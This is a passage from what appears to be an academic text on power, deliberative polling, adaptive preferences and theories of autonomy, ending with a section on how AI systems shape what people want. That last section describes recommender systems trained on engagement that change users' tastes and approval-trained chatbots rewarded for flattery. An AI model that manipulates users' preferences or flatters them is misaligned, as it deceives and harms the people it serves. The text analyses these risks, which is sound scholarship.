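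*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how a deliberative poll works. The organisers ask a random sample of the population for their opinions, then invite them to spend a weekend together. The briefing materials give arguments for and against each option, and an advisory committee whose members disagree about the issue checks them beforehand for balance and accuracy.

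When the participants arrive, the organisers divide them at random into groups of a dozen or so. Each group has a moderator, who is trained to hide their own opinion and tries to make sure the group covers the arguments on both sides. The group also agrees on questions, which it puts to a panel of opposing experts in front of everyone. At the end, participants fill in the original questionnaire again in private. There is no show of hands, and the groups do not have to reach agreement.

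Where they can afford it, the organisers also recruit a control group, who answer both questionnaires but receive no briefing and join no discussion. If P₁ and P₂ are the participants' average answers before and after the weekend, and C₁ and C₂ are the control group's, the estimated effect is

(P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

At one such weekend in 2019, Democrats rated how warmly they felt towards Republicans on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants' average rose by 13.07 points, while the control group's fell by 0.69, so the estimated effect was 13.76 points.

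The formula gives the effect of the whole weekend on the people who came, but it cannot separate the effects of the briefing, the discussions and the experts. Fishkin and his co-authors say that when organisers tested the parts separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. But Martin Gilens changed people's opinions about prisons and foreign aid with single facts, so the result may depend on which facts people receive. To conclude that the whole public would have changed in the same way, one must also assume that the people who came resemble those who stayed at home.

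### Electricity in Texas

In the 1990s the Public Utility Commission of Texas required electric companies to take customers' preferences into account when planning future supplies. Few customers had any opinion about power plants. The companies had tried focus groups, which were too small to represent the public, and open meetings, which mostly attracted people with a lot at stake. Between 1996 and 1998, eight companies held deliberative polls instead. *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane 1999) reports that each poll had between 170 and 232 participants, 1,661 in all. Committees that included consumer groups, environmentalists, shareholders and the oil industry wrote the participants' briefings.

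The share of participants willing to pay something extra for purposes such as more wind or solar power rose from 52 percent before the discussions to 84 percent afterwards. But fewer of them wanted renewable energy to have the highest priority, apparently because they had learned that it was expensive and could not yet supply most of what the state needed. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) adds that in every poll, more people wanted their company to start by helping customers use less electricity after the discussions than before.

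The participants learned some facts but not others. In Corpus Christi, the share who knew which energy source produced most of their electricity rose from 20 to 68 percent, but the share who knew how much of their bill paid for fuel fell from 22 to 14 percent.

These polls had no control group. Luskin and colleagues argue, plausibly, that nothing else in the news at the time would have changed people's opinions about electricity. The switch from a telephone interview to a paper questionnaire could also have affected the answers. But people tend to sound more generous to an interviewer than on paper, so if anything the switch should have lowered the number willing to pay.

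The low turnout matters more. On average, only about 8 percent of the people the interviewers tried to reach attended a meeting. Luskin and colleagues compared the participants with people who gave a first interview and then stayed at home, and found significant differences on just 6 percent of the policy questions, which is about what chance would produce. They could not make this comparison for people who refused the first interview.

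According to Lehr and colleagues, the results surprised both the companies and the regulators. Texas companies and private developers later built more than 1,000 megawatts of renewable capacity, and a 1999 law required electricity retailers to get about 3 percent of their supply from renewable sources by 2009. Two of the report's four authors helped run the polls, but they acknowledge that good wind and better technology also mattered. They say less about fossil fuels, although Luskin and colleagues found that support for building new fossil fuel plants also rose, in Corpus Christi from 0.45 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

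### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. Another 844 people formed the control group. The participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated each from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Democrats and Republicans were sharply opposed on 26 of them at the start. The table gives the average ratings for six of these 26.

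| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | 3.3 → 2.44 | 7.9 → 5.32 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 |
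| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 |

Some of these changes were very large for a single weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home first fell from 79 to 40 percent, and the share of Democrats who supported the savings bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. The control group hardly changed. The two parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, though not on the Green New Deal.

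Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months after the weekend. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into one score, from most liberal to most conservative. The participants had moved most of the way back to their old positions, and once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the effect seemed to have disappeared.

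A year after the weekend, just before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28.2 points among the participants but by only 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this gap to a "civic awakening". Participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their own opinions worth listening to.

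This may explain some of the gap, but only a little of it. If the whole gap came from people switching between the two candidates, the weekend would have had to raise the chance of voting for Biden by about 12 points. The researchers estimated that opinion changes over the weekend accounted for about 2 points of the effect in the whole sample and 6 among people in the middle of the political range. They also show that differences in who dropped out of the two groups did not cause the gap. But the participants had agreed to travel to Dallas and talk politics for several days, and they may have differed from the control group in ways the surveys did not measure.

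### Technology companies ask the public about AI

Technology companies have started to sponsor deliberative polls about their own products. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on generative AI for 1,545 participants with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy (CDDRL, *Science and Technology*). Tech Policy Press reports that people at the recent forums on chatbots and agents were open to various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed.

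In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India deliberated on an online platform. Non-profit organisations and academics checked the briefings for balance. Participants supported using agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these uses if, for example, the agent had to ask for approval before it finished an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms rather than guess. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

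The Lab's announcement and Meta's summary describe these conclusions in words, but they don't give participants' answers from before and after the discussions or mention a control group. Readers therefore can't tell from either document whether deliberating changed participants' minds. The Lab has announced a second forum for 2026 with more companies.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports an October 2025 poll with a stronger design. The poll concerned Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and health care. It had 202 participants from across the country and 273 controls, plus 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. The Colorado sample is small. Even if it were perfectly random, a result of 50 percent among 52 people would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

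### Whether considered preferences are real interests

The case for treating the results as real interests is that B, not an observer, decides what is good for B. The participants hear several sides from people who can respond, and they fill in the final questionnaire where no neighbour or employer can see it. Because they have learned more and can state their own views, nobody has to estimate what they would think if they knew more, as Bartels did with his model.

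The Texas polls support this argument. Most customers at most of the companies said that their company should do more to develop renewable energy. The results surprised the companies, which had paid for the polls. This is good evidence that the companies were not dictating the answers, even though customers depended on them for electricity and might have been expected to flatter them.

Fishkin makes a more modest claim, that a poll can show what the public would think under good conditions. This differs from showing people's real interests, because people who deliberate about policy do not think only of themselves. Fishkin and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's hope that a citizen who takes part in public decisions will learn "to weigh interests not his own". Connolly defines interests by what a person would choose for himself, which excludes choices made out of concern for others. Republicans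 who became more willing to admit refugees had not discovered that doing so would benefit Republicans. Their new opinion may be better, but it tells us little about their own interests.

Deliberative poll results are a better guide to people's interests when a policy affects the participants themselves. A Texan who says she will pay two dollars a month more for wind power is at least partly weighing a cost to her own household. Similarly, mill town residents who deliberate about smoke are considering the air they breathe.

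### Who chooses the question

Organisers decide what a deliberative poll is about, which is the kind of control that Bachrach and Baratz thought Dahl had missed. The proposals for America in One Room came from ideas that presidential candidates and other policy makers were already discussing. The six companies' forum asked how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them, so people who would prefer that nobody built such agents would have had trouble saying so in their answers.

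In the Texas polls, the opinions participants formed about competition between electricity companies when it was barely discussed were a poor guide to opinions after a proper discussion. When the companies ran the first three polls, breaking up the electricity monopolies was not yet a prominent issue, and the briefings barely mentioned it. The questionnaires asked about competition anyway, and participants became less favourable to it. By the time of the other five polls, the breakup had become a major political issue, and the briefings and experts discussed it directly. Support for competition then rose in some places and fell in others, and most of the changes were too small to be statistically significant.

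The organisers of America in One Room partly addressed this problem by taking most of the five broad areas from a survey of what the public wanted the candidates to discuss. Participants can also raise arguments that are not in the briefing, but they cannot add a proposal to the final questionnaire, because it has to match the first one.

An advisory committee works best when every side of a dispute already has somebody to speak for it. In Texas, environmentalists and oil companies had been arguing for years and could spot each other's omissions. In the mill town nobody has ever complained about the smoke, so an organiser who asks local groups to send representatives may get the mill, the union, the church and the shopkeepers. They could agree on a balanced briefing about the mill's taxes without anyone mentioning health. The organiser could invite a doctor from outside, but that means deciding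 in advance that smoke is an issue.

### Who speaks and who follows

The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that discussion favours people who already have status. Educated people are more used to arguing in the calm, general style that others take as a sign of good reasoning. Groups also tend to discount what women, poor people and members of racial minorities say, even when their reasons are good. If she is right, a group's considered opinion may largely be that of its most privileged members, which the others may sincerely adopt. The group would then exercise the third dimension of power over some of its own members.

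There is good evidence that status affects who talks. In 2012, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker published a study of 94 small groups that had to decide how to share out money. When women were in the minority and the group decided by majority vote, they spoke much less than men, but the gap closed when the group had to agree unanimously. So the rules of a discussion can reduce the effect of status. Deliberative polls have moderators who encourage quiet people to speak, and the participants don't have to reach a joint decision.

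Robert Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, and reported in 2022 that the socially advantaged had not regularly or strongly pulled opinions towards their own. In the Texas polls, too, income, education and sex explained very little about whose opinions changed. Two of the four researchers had run such polls for years, but the result is still fairly strong evidence against domination as they measured it. It does not fully answer Sanders, because an argument that a shy person never makes cannot change anyone's opinion, and comparing the two questionnaires would not show that it was missing.

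The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worries instead that people who already lean one way tend to lean further that way after discussing an issue together. They hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they want to keep up with the rest of the group. In 2005 he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The Boulder groups became more liberal on subjects such as climate change, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative.

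Deliberative polls are designed to prevent this through mixed groups, balanced briefings and private answers. The results from Dallas suggest that this design works when the population is divided. Among participants who started at the end of the scale, the two parties moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of that would happen anyway, because people at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but the result also held in comparison with the control group.

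Random groups offer much less protection in a town where nearly everyone agrees. If 5 percent of the mill town's residents privately mind the smoke and the organisers form groups of 13, the chance that a group contains none of these people is 0.95¹³, or about 51 percent. About half the groups would then have nobody to speak against the smoke from conviction, and their members would depend on the briefing and the experts for the other side. The third dimension of power is supposed to produce towns like this one, so the method is weakest in the cases that interest Lukes most.

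Participants may also follow a persuasive expert. The Texas polls help to test this, because 231 experts appeared across the eight events, most of them only once, and the changes in opinion were broadly similar. In the first three polls, which used nearly the same questions, no item moved significantly in opposite directions at different events. A single persuasive speaker therefore cannot explain the results. This comparison would not detect a bias that all the events shared, for example in how the organisers framed the choices.

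### Opinions that fade

The Dallas participants mostly returned to their earlier opinions within ten months. Fishkin and colleagues reply that this does not matter for consulting the public, since the point is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards people forget, and go back to their friends and their usual news.

This is a fair defence of the poll as advice to a government, but it leaves open whether the participants' real opinions are the ones they formed at the poll or the ones they returned to afterwards. Like the Fox News viewers whom researchers paid to watch CNN, they returned to their old opinions and their old news at the same time. To test whether the old news brought back the old opinions, a researcher could keep giving some participants balanced arguments after they go home. If their new opinions lasted, those opinions would be more than an effect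 of the weekend, though the arguments would also be influencing them.

Some changes of opinion last. More than a year after the Corpus Christi poll, the company asked the participants about charging every customer 25 to 50 cents a month for a new wind farm. They found this acceptable and suggested that the company might do more. The result is useful, but the company was defending its plan at the time and supplied the information about it, and such a small charge is not a demanding test of the participants' conviction.

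Relative autonomy doesn't require removing every influence, so a good deliberative poll can increase it without undoing people's upbringing. Participants become more independent of any one source than they were at home, but how much more depends on whether the briefing includes what A has kept from them. In the mill town, a poll that included the suppressed report on coughs would be a strong test of whether the mill had kept people content by hiding it. Without the report, the poll could make the mill's influence look like the town's considered judgement.

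### Software as moderator

Human moderators and hotel rooms are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to do without them. Stanford's online platform uses software to moderate small groups by video. It manages the queue of speakers, limits how long they talk and encourages those who have said little. Fishkin and colleagues report that up to 1,000 people in 104 groups have used it in a single project. Software can share out speaking time more strictly than most human moderators would. This meets part of Sanders's objection, but the software cannot make participants take a cleaner's argument as seriously as a lawyer's.

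Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave AI a larger role in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a fair discussion. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, the system drafts revised versions, and the members choose between them.

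The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated the machine's statements clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the process. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements incorporated dissenting members' criticisms while respecting the majority's position. They repeated the main results with a sample that matched the British population.

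Later research gives more reason for caution. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported in 2025 that Germans in a survey experiment were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. If those who distrust AI stay away, the participants will represent the public less well. Another team, which included one of the Habermas Machine's developers, found that language models tended to underrepresent minority opinions when summarising public deliberations. That seems to conflict with the result of Tessler and colleagues, but the tasks differ, because people can object to the Habermas Machine's draft of their views but not to a one-off summary.

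For a researcher looking for real interests, the machine's goal is a bigger problem than its accuracy. It uses what a group's members write to find a statement they will endorse. It does not bring in opposing experts or require anyone to check whether the members' opinions rest on true beliefs. In the mill town, it might produce a clear and fair statement that the smoke is worth tolerating, and nearly everyone would sign it. The statement would accurately report what the residents think, including any opinions they hold because of the mill's influence.

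## Judging how a preference was formed instead of what it is for

Nearly everyone in the mill town might say that the smoke is worth tolerating. A researcher who suspects that the mill has shaped this view could argue that the residents would want something else if they knew more or had discussed it properly, but then she has to decide which facts they would need and what counts as proper discussion. Many philosophers of autonomy would have her ask instead whether the preference is the residents' own, and answer by finding out how they came to hold it. If this works, she doesn't have to say what they ought to want.

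### The fox and the grapes

Adaptive preferences are hard to judge by how they were formed, because the people who have them are sincere. Jon Elster doubted that rulers could produce resignation on purpose, and was mainly interested in how people produce it in themselves, as the fox does when he decides that the grapes are sour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Elster thought this happened unconsciously, "behind the back" of the person. He distinguished it from character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can get.

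Elster didn't offer a full definition of autonomous wants, but he proposed a condition that the fox fails. If a person strictly prefers option x to option y when one set of options is open to him, he must not strictly prefer y to x when a different set is open, though he may become indifferent between them. The fox preferred eating the grapes to going without while he thought he could have them, but preferred going without once he thought he couldn't.

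Elster also suggested that necessity has not shaped a person's want if she is free both to do what she wants and not to do it. A fundamentalist Christian who refuses life-saving treatment passes this test, because the hospital has offered the treatment and she could accept it. But this shows only that a lack of options did not cause her refusal. Her church may have taught her to refuse.

Enoch (2020) argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that fewer preferences are adaptive than people think. Suppose a teenager most wants to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She finds that she lacks the talent for music and chooses philosophy. Her preferences have not adapted, because she always preferred philosophy to law. Her preference becomes adaptive only if she convinces herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. Similarly, a fox who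 gives up on the grapes because the climb is dangerous may still want them.

By this standard, the steelworker who puts up with smoke to keep his job has no adaptive preference, because he would take clean air if his job were safe. A resident of the mill town has one only if she would keep the smoke even if clean air didn't lower her wages, and she prefers it because clean air was never available. If the newspaper taught her that soot is harmless, her preference rests on a false belief, which Enoch treats as a separate problem.

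### People who ask for little

Adaptive preferences worry people who study poverty, because someone who has learned to ask for little may seem to need little. Amartya Sen's best-known evidence is the 1944 Bengal survey, in which hardly any of the widows complained about their health. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, describes how such answers could arise without anybody lying to the widows. People who think their hardship is unavoidable take pleasure in small mercies and avoid disappointment by "cutting desires to shape".

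Sen also thinks that modest wants can make deprivation worse. He treats a household as two people who both gain by cooperating but have to divide what they produce. He argues that a person tends to get a worse deal if she would be the worse off of the two without cooperation, or if she attaches less value to her own well-being. A wife who expects little may then get less schooling or less chance of paid work, which weakens her position in later bargaining.

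This mechanism is plausible, and it does not require the husband to manipulate his wife deliberately. But Sen gives only the direction of the effects, and his evidence also fits the simpler explanation that women who earn money can bargain harder even if their wants have not changed. In the Indian states of Punjab and Haryana, where few women earned money outside the home, there were about 88 women for every 100 men. There were 103 in the southern state of Kerala, where women had a larger role in outside work.

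Sen, like Martha Nussbaum, judges well-being by people's capabilities, so he can call an underfed wife deprived without deciding whether her wants are her own. One of Nussbaum's examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's abuse was "painful and bad" but part of a woman's lot. On Enoch's stricter definition, Vasanti may not have had an adaptive preference. She disliked the abuse and may have stayed only because she saw no better option.

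The philosopher Serene Khader calls a person's preference adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with her basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and she would probably give it up after examining it in better conditions. Khader's cases include women in South Asia who go hungry to give their husbands and sons more than enough to eat. She thinks that such women can still be autonomous, so an aid worker can try to improve their circumstances without treating them as unable to decide. The last of her three conditions is useful because an aid programme can test it. But her definition requires a view about what is good for people, which procedural tests are meant to avoid.

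### Tests that name no correct interests

Two invented examples help show how procedural tests work. One is a maid who has served a mill owner's family since she was fourteen, as her mother did. She defers to the family in everything and is glad to be someone who defers. The other is a young man who joined a cult after weeks of little sleep, constant praise and no contact with his relatives. He follows the leader's rules exactly and is grateful for them.

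| Test | A want is the person's own if | The maid | The cult member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Frankfurt | She wants to have it and identifies with it wholeheartedly | Passes | Passes |
| Gerald Dworkin | She accepts it on reflection, and nothing has subverted her reflection | Passes, if her upbringing left her able to question her place | Fails, if exhaustion and isolation wore down his judgement |
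| John Christman, 1991 | She did not resist its development, or would not have if she had paid attention to it | Probably passes | Passes only if he would have accepted the recruiters' methods had he noticed them |
| John Christman, 2009 | She can reflect competently, and would not feel alienated from it if she reflected, without distortion, on how it arose | Depends on how she reacts to the history | Depends on how he would react once free of the cult |

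Frankfurt's example is an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. The maid and the cult member have no such conflict, so Frankfurt has no reason to doubt that their wants are their own.

Christman's later test is the most useful to a researcher, who can partly carry it out. By "alienated" he means that the person judges the want negatively or feels negatively about it. Suppose the researcher tells the maid that the owner's family paid for the village school, where boys learned bookkeeping and girls learned to wait at table. The maid may laugh and say she would have hated bookkeeping, or she may go quiet and ask about evening classes a month later. Either way, the test relies on the maid's response, so the researcher doesn't need an opinion about whether domestic service is a good life.

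The cult member is harder to test. If the researcher shows him that the leader staged a miracle, he may say that God works through tricks. His answer counts only if he is reflecting without distortion, so he would have to leave the cult first. By the time he could reflect that way, he would probably have spent months with relatives who hate the cult, and any disgust he felt toward it might come from them.

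### Power as intrusion

David West applied a similar idea when he defined power as an intrusion on the way people form their own interests. In his 1987 reply to Lukes, he called the activities through which people form and discover their interests "formative practices", and he counted an influence on these practices as power only if it was unwanted.

West accepted that people always form their interests with other people, but thought they can do so freely. He wanted researchers to study existing practices in which people make things and take part with their whole selves, not just their intellects. He found neither Michel Foucault's account of power nor Jürgen Habermas's ideal of discussion adequate for this purpose.

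In the mill town, the researcher can look for any letters or minutes that record whether the owner closed the reading room and forbade meetings in the yard. If he did, she can call it an intrusion without taking a position on the smoke. The women's groups in Andhra Pradesh were also formative practices, and a husband who kept his wife from attending would have intruded on hers.

The difficulty is the word "unwanted", since the cult member welcomed his recruiters and the maid liked her school. If West meant influence that people object to at the time, then the power that shapes wants most successfully would not count as power. If he meant influence they would have objected to had they understood it, then he needs a counterfactual much like Christman's. His definition also helps little in cases where there was never anything like a reading room for anyone to close.

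### Endorsing what oppression teaches

Frankfurt trusts a person's wants about her own wants, but whatever shaped the lower ones may have shaped the higher ones too. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, imagines a gay man in a religious community that abhors his sexuality. Relationships with men are closed to him, so he comes to prefer relationships with women. The community also restricts what kind of person he can be, so he comes to prefer having that preference and being someone who prefers it. His wants agree at every level because the same pressure shaped them all.

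Testing the higher wants against still higher ones starts a regress. Frankfurt ends it by requiring the person to be wholehearted, but a hypnotist could in principle implant wholeheartedness too. Enoch considers a last defence of Frankfurt, that a woman who wholeheartedly starves herself for her husband has no self left that could object. Oppression would then be complete just when nothing seems wrong, which Enoch finds too depressing to accept if any better account exists.

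Christman escapes the regress by asking about the want's history, but his test has a similar weakness. Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. Benson argued in 1991 that she has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so deeply that she would not have resisted them even if she had noticed it happening. She therefore passes Christman's 1991 test.

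Natalie Stoljar made a related objection in 2000, using the sociologist Kristin Luker's interviews with women at a Californian abortion clinic who had taken risks with contraception. Many had reasoned about the costs, and one cost of getting contraceptives was admitting that they planned to have sex. Stoljar argued that these women could satisfy procedural tests, even though this cost existed only because of a norm that women should not plan to have sex.

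Christman's defenders could reply that the student's acceptance of these norms does not count because such norms distort reflection. But people absorb all their norms, including the ones they would use to criticise the fashion industry. Deciding which of these distort reflection and which make it possible requires a view about which norms are bad, so the test is no longer neutral.

Christman accepts instead that a person can be oppressed and autonomous. This position is more defensible than his critics allow. One can condemn a law that keeps women at home without claiming that every woman who supports it fails to speak for herself. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and wear the veil in public. They know that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty it signifies and the standing it gives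 them. Overruling them because the norm is oppressive would again invite the charge of condescension.

Marilyn Friedman takes a middle position. She thinks a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of religious commitments she really cares about can be autonomous, but less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. This seems right about many marriages. It also means that Friedman's measure of how autonomous someone is, unlike her test of whether they are autonomous at all, depends on what they want.

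### Adding values or circumstances

Other philosophers have openly given up neutrality. On "strong substantive" accounts, certain wants, such as a wish to be subservient, can never be autonomous, so the maid's deference is not autonomous whatever her history. "Weak substantive" accounts put no direct limits on what people may want but require an attitude such as self-respect. On these accounts, the maid's deference could be autonomous if she sees herself as the family's equal and defers to them because it is her job.

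Relational accounts begin from the fact that people become autonomous through parents, teachers and friends, so bad relationships can stunt their ability to reflect. Marina Oshana goes further and defines autonomy partly by a person's circumstances. On her account, a person must have actual power over the important choices in her life, so a maid with no savings and nowhere else to work would lack autonomy however carefully she had thought about her situation. A researcher can easily check the maid's circumstances, but would learn only that she is trapped. She may hate being trapped, in which case nobody has shaped her wants.

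Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a set of skills, including introspection and imagination, that upbringing can damage. She reports on education programmes for women in places that practise genital cutting. In one, women explored their feelings about sexuality, and in another they imagined the lives of women who share their religion but not their culture. This suggests a practical test, in which the researcher strengthens people's skills and then sees what they want. But a programme in which women imagine the grief of families whose daughters have died also directs their attention to reasons for stopping the practice, and this may explain some of its effect.

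Enoch objects to any test of autonomy based on the content of a preference. If someone uses unjust means to turn a cruel man's wants into kind ones, the new wants are good but not autonomous. A woman might also go hungry for her husband purely out of love, in a society where nobody expects it. Her choice may be unwise, but Enoch thinks it is still autonomous. The usual case troubles him because a patriarchal society has pushed the woman towards going hungry.

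### Injustice in a preference's history

Enoch therefore proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice to the person herself helped to cause it in the appropriate way. In his example, a kidnapper keeps a man for years in a room with a piano. If the man comes to love playing, the love is still his own, because the wrongness of the kidnapping played no part in causing it.

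On this account, the graver the injustice and the larger its part in causing a preference, the less autonomous the preference is. Enoch also allows that a person can later make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and then endorsing it. He does not claim that only injustice can undermine autonomy.

The fox's preference may be irrational, but nobody wronged him. If he had been entitled to the grapes and someone had taken them away, his change of mind would not have been fully autonomous. If the cult member's recruiters deceived him, they wronged him, and his devotion is not fully his own. Whether the maid's preference is fully autonomous depends on whether her upbringing violated her rights, perhaps by denying girls an education that the boys received.

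Enoch suggests in a note that a preference may still be autonomous if injustice and something else would each have been enough to produce it. Suppose that the mill's newspaper and the town's church would each have persuaded the residents to accept the smoke, but only the newspaper hid evidence. Lukes would say that the newspaper exercised "operative" power over the residents. So the mill can have power over what people want even though, on Enoch's test, their preferences may be autonomous.

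Pettigrew raises two objections. In his first example, a gay man in a homophobic society likes to solve his problems alone, but he cannot overcome the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he reluctantly joins an activist group. He comes to prefer working with others, even if he could now succeed alone. Oppression caused this preference, yet it is hard to believe that it isn't his. Enoch might reply that the injustice did not shape the man's preference in the appropriate way, but he admits that he cannot say precisely what the appropriate way is.

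Pettigrew's other objection is that the test may be circular. He imagines a society that leads women to be moderately altruistic and men to be moderately self-centred, then offers each group roles that suit those preferences. Whether this is unjust seems to depend partly on whether the preferences are suspect, and on Enoch's account that depends on whether the society is unjust. The objection is strongest where everyone is comfortable and the only possible complaint is about their preferences. It matters less in the mill town, where the researcher doesn't have to judge the residents' liking for smoke before she can argue that the owner wronged them by hiding the report on coughs.

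### Room to make up one's own mind

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew proposes judging a preference by the mechanism that formed it. A person whose bullying family punished every selfish wish may become truly altruistic, because sincere altruists never slip up and express one. Pettigrew thinks it would still be somewhat wrong to accept an ornament from her as a gift. Someone else may agree to risky surgery because everything around him teaches that only productive lives have value. The altruist's family left her little room to decide. The surgical patient had room but lacked the resources to decide well, such as other ways of thinking.

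Pettigrew contrasts these cases with that of Holt, who never wanted children but has one under unjust pressure from society and a partner. Through raising the child, Holt comes to see play that once seemed dull as a way of forming a bond, and comes to value being a parent. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, because the new preference came from attending closely to parenting itself.

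This is another reason to trust the opinions that the students in Beijing formed after reading foreign news. The researchers paid them to read the news itself and then left them to judge it.

But attention is not enough, since the cult member has attended carefully to his leader's teachings for years. He lacks access to other ideas, so the judgement about his preference has to rest mostly on his resources. Nobody can say in general how many alternatives a person needs, or how much information. Holt's partner could also cite the happy outcome to defend the pressure, but Pettigrew's claim concerns only the later consent and does not excuse how the first child came about.

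### Whether real interests come back

A procedural test avoids naming what people should want. If residents like the smoke only because the mill owner hid the report, the researcher can say that this preference is not fully their own, even if she shares it. That supports the claim that the mill shaped their wants, but it does not show that they have a real interest in clean air, because they might have decided to keep the smoke even if they had read the report.

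The tests also leave the researcher with some familiar problems. Christman's question about what a person would feel if she reflected without distortion has the same form as Lukes's question about what she would choose under relative autonomy. Enoch's test needs a theory of justice, because the researcher can't claim that the owner wronged the residents without claiming that they had a right to know about the soot. The obvious reason they had that right is that soot damages lungs and people have an interest in healthy lungs, so she is again relying on an interest that doesn't depend on what the residents currently want.

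But she needs to assume less than before. People who disagree about whether the smoke is worth the wages can agree that the owner should not have hidden the report. Enoch points out that paradigm cases of injustice are usually enough, without a full theory. This helps when somebody did something plainly wrong, but much less when a church has sincerely taught a child what it believes.

Enoch also gives a better answer to the judge who wants to impose treatment on the fundamentalist Christian. He distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments, which he calls nonalienation, from having the last word, which he calls sovereignty. Even if her refusal came from an injustice, overruling her would violate her sovereignty. So the judge may doubt that her preference is fully hers and still have a strong reason to leave the decision to her.

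Enoch's test can also depend on facts that seem remote from the person. If hardship taught the widows in Bengal to expect little, their low expectations may be entirely their own unless the hardship was an injustice. Sen argues that Bengal had as much food per head during the 1943 famine as in earlier years, and that people starved because they could no longer afford it. That makes injustice more likely. But a doctor could treat the widows without knowing who was to blame for the famine, and it would be strange if a researcher had to settle that question before she could say whether their expectations were their own.

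## How AI systems change what people want, and what has been measured

The mill's newspaper was the same for every resident, and the owner could only guess at its effect. A company that runs a social media feed or a chatbot can show each person something different and record the response within seconds. Such systems can shape preferences by selecting what people see, drafting their words or advising them. Their developers may also train them to increase measures such as engagement or approval, which a system can raise by changing users as well as by serving them.

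### How the influence works

Feeds and search engines select what people see much as newspapers did, by putting a few of the thousands of available items at the top. People cannot take up a cause or a hobby they never come across, and if they see the same view every day, they may assume that most people hold it.

A writing assistant that finishes sentences suggests words before the writer has decided what she thinks, and if she accepts them, her text takes on the assistant's slant. She may then come to agree with what she has written, as students in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment did after calling a dull task interesting. A chatbot that gives advice can also influence which considerations she thinks about.

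It is less obvious how training can lead a system to change what people want. Suppose, as an invented example, that a video service measures success in minutes watched. One user watches ten minutes of cooking videos a day. She would watch only two minutes of angry political videos a day at first, but after five days of seeing nothing else she would get a taste for them and watch thirty. A system that picks whatever she will watch longest today shows her cooking, and she watches 300 minutes in a month. A system that developers train to maximise the monthly total does better by showing her politics, because she watches 10 minutes over the first five days and 750 over the other twenty-five. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants to make her angrier.

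Developers have often trained chatbots on approval. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. People judge a chatbot's answers, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, and they use its predictions as the reward when adjusting the chatbot. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so this can reward flattery. But a rating of one answer doesn't reward a change in the user that brings benefits only a month later. Training on approval therefore more clearly encourages telling people what they want to hear than changing what they want.

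### Lazar's argument about power

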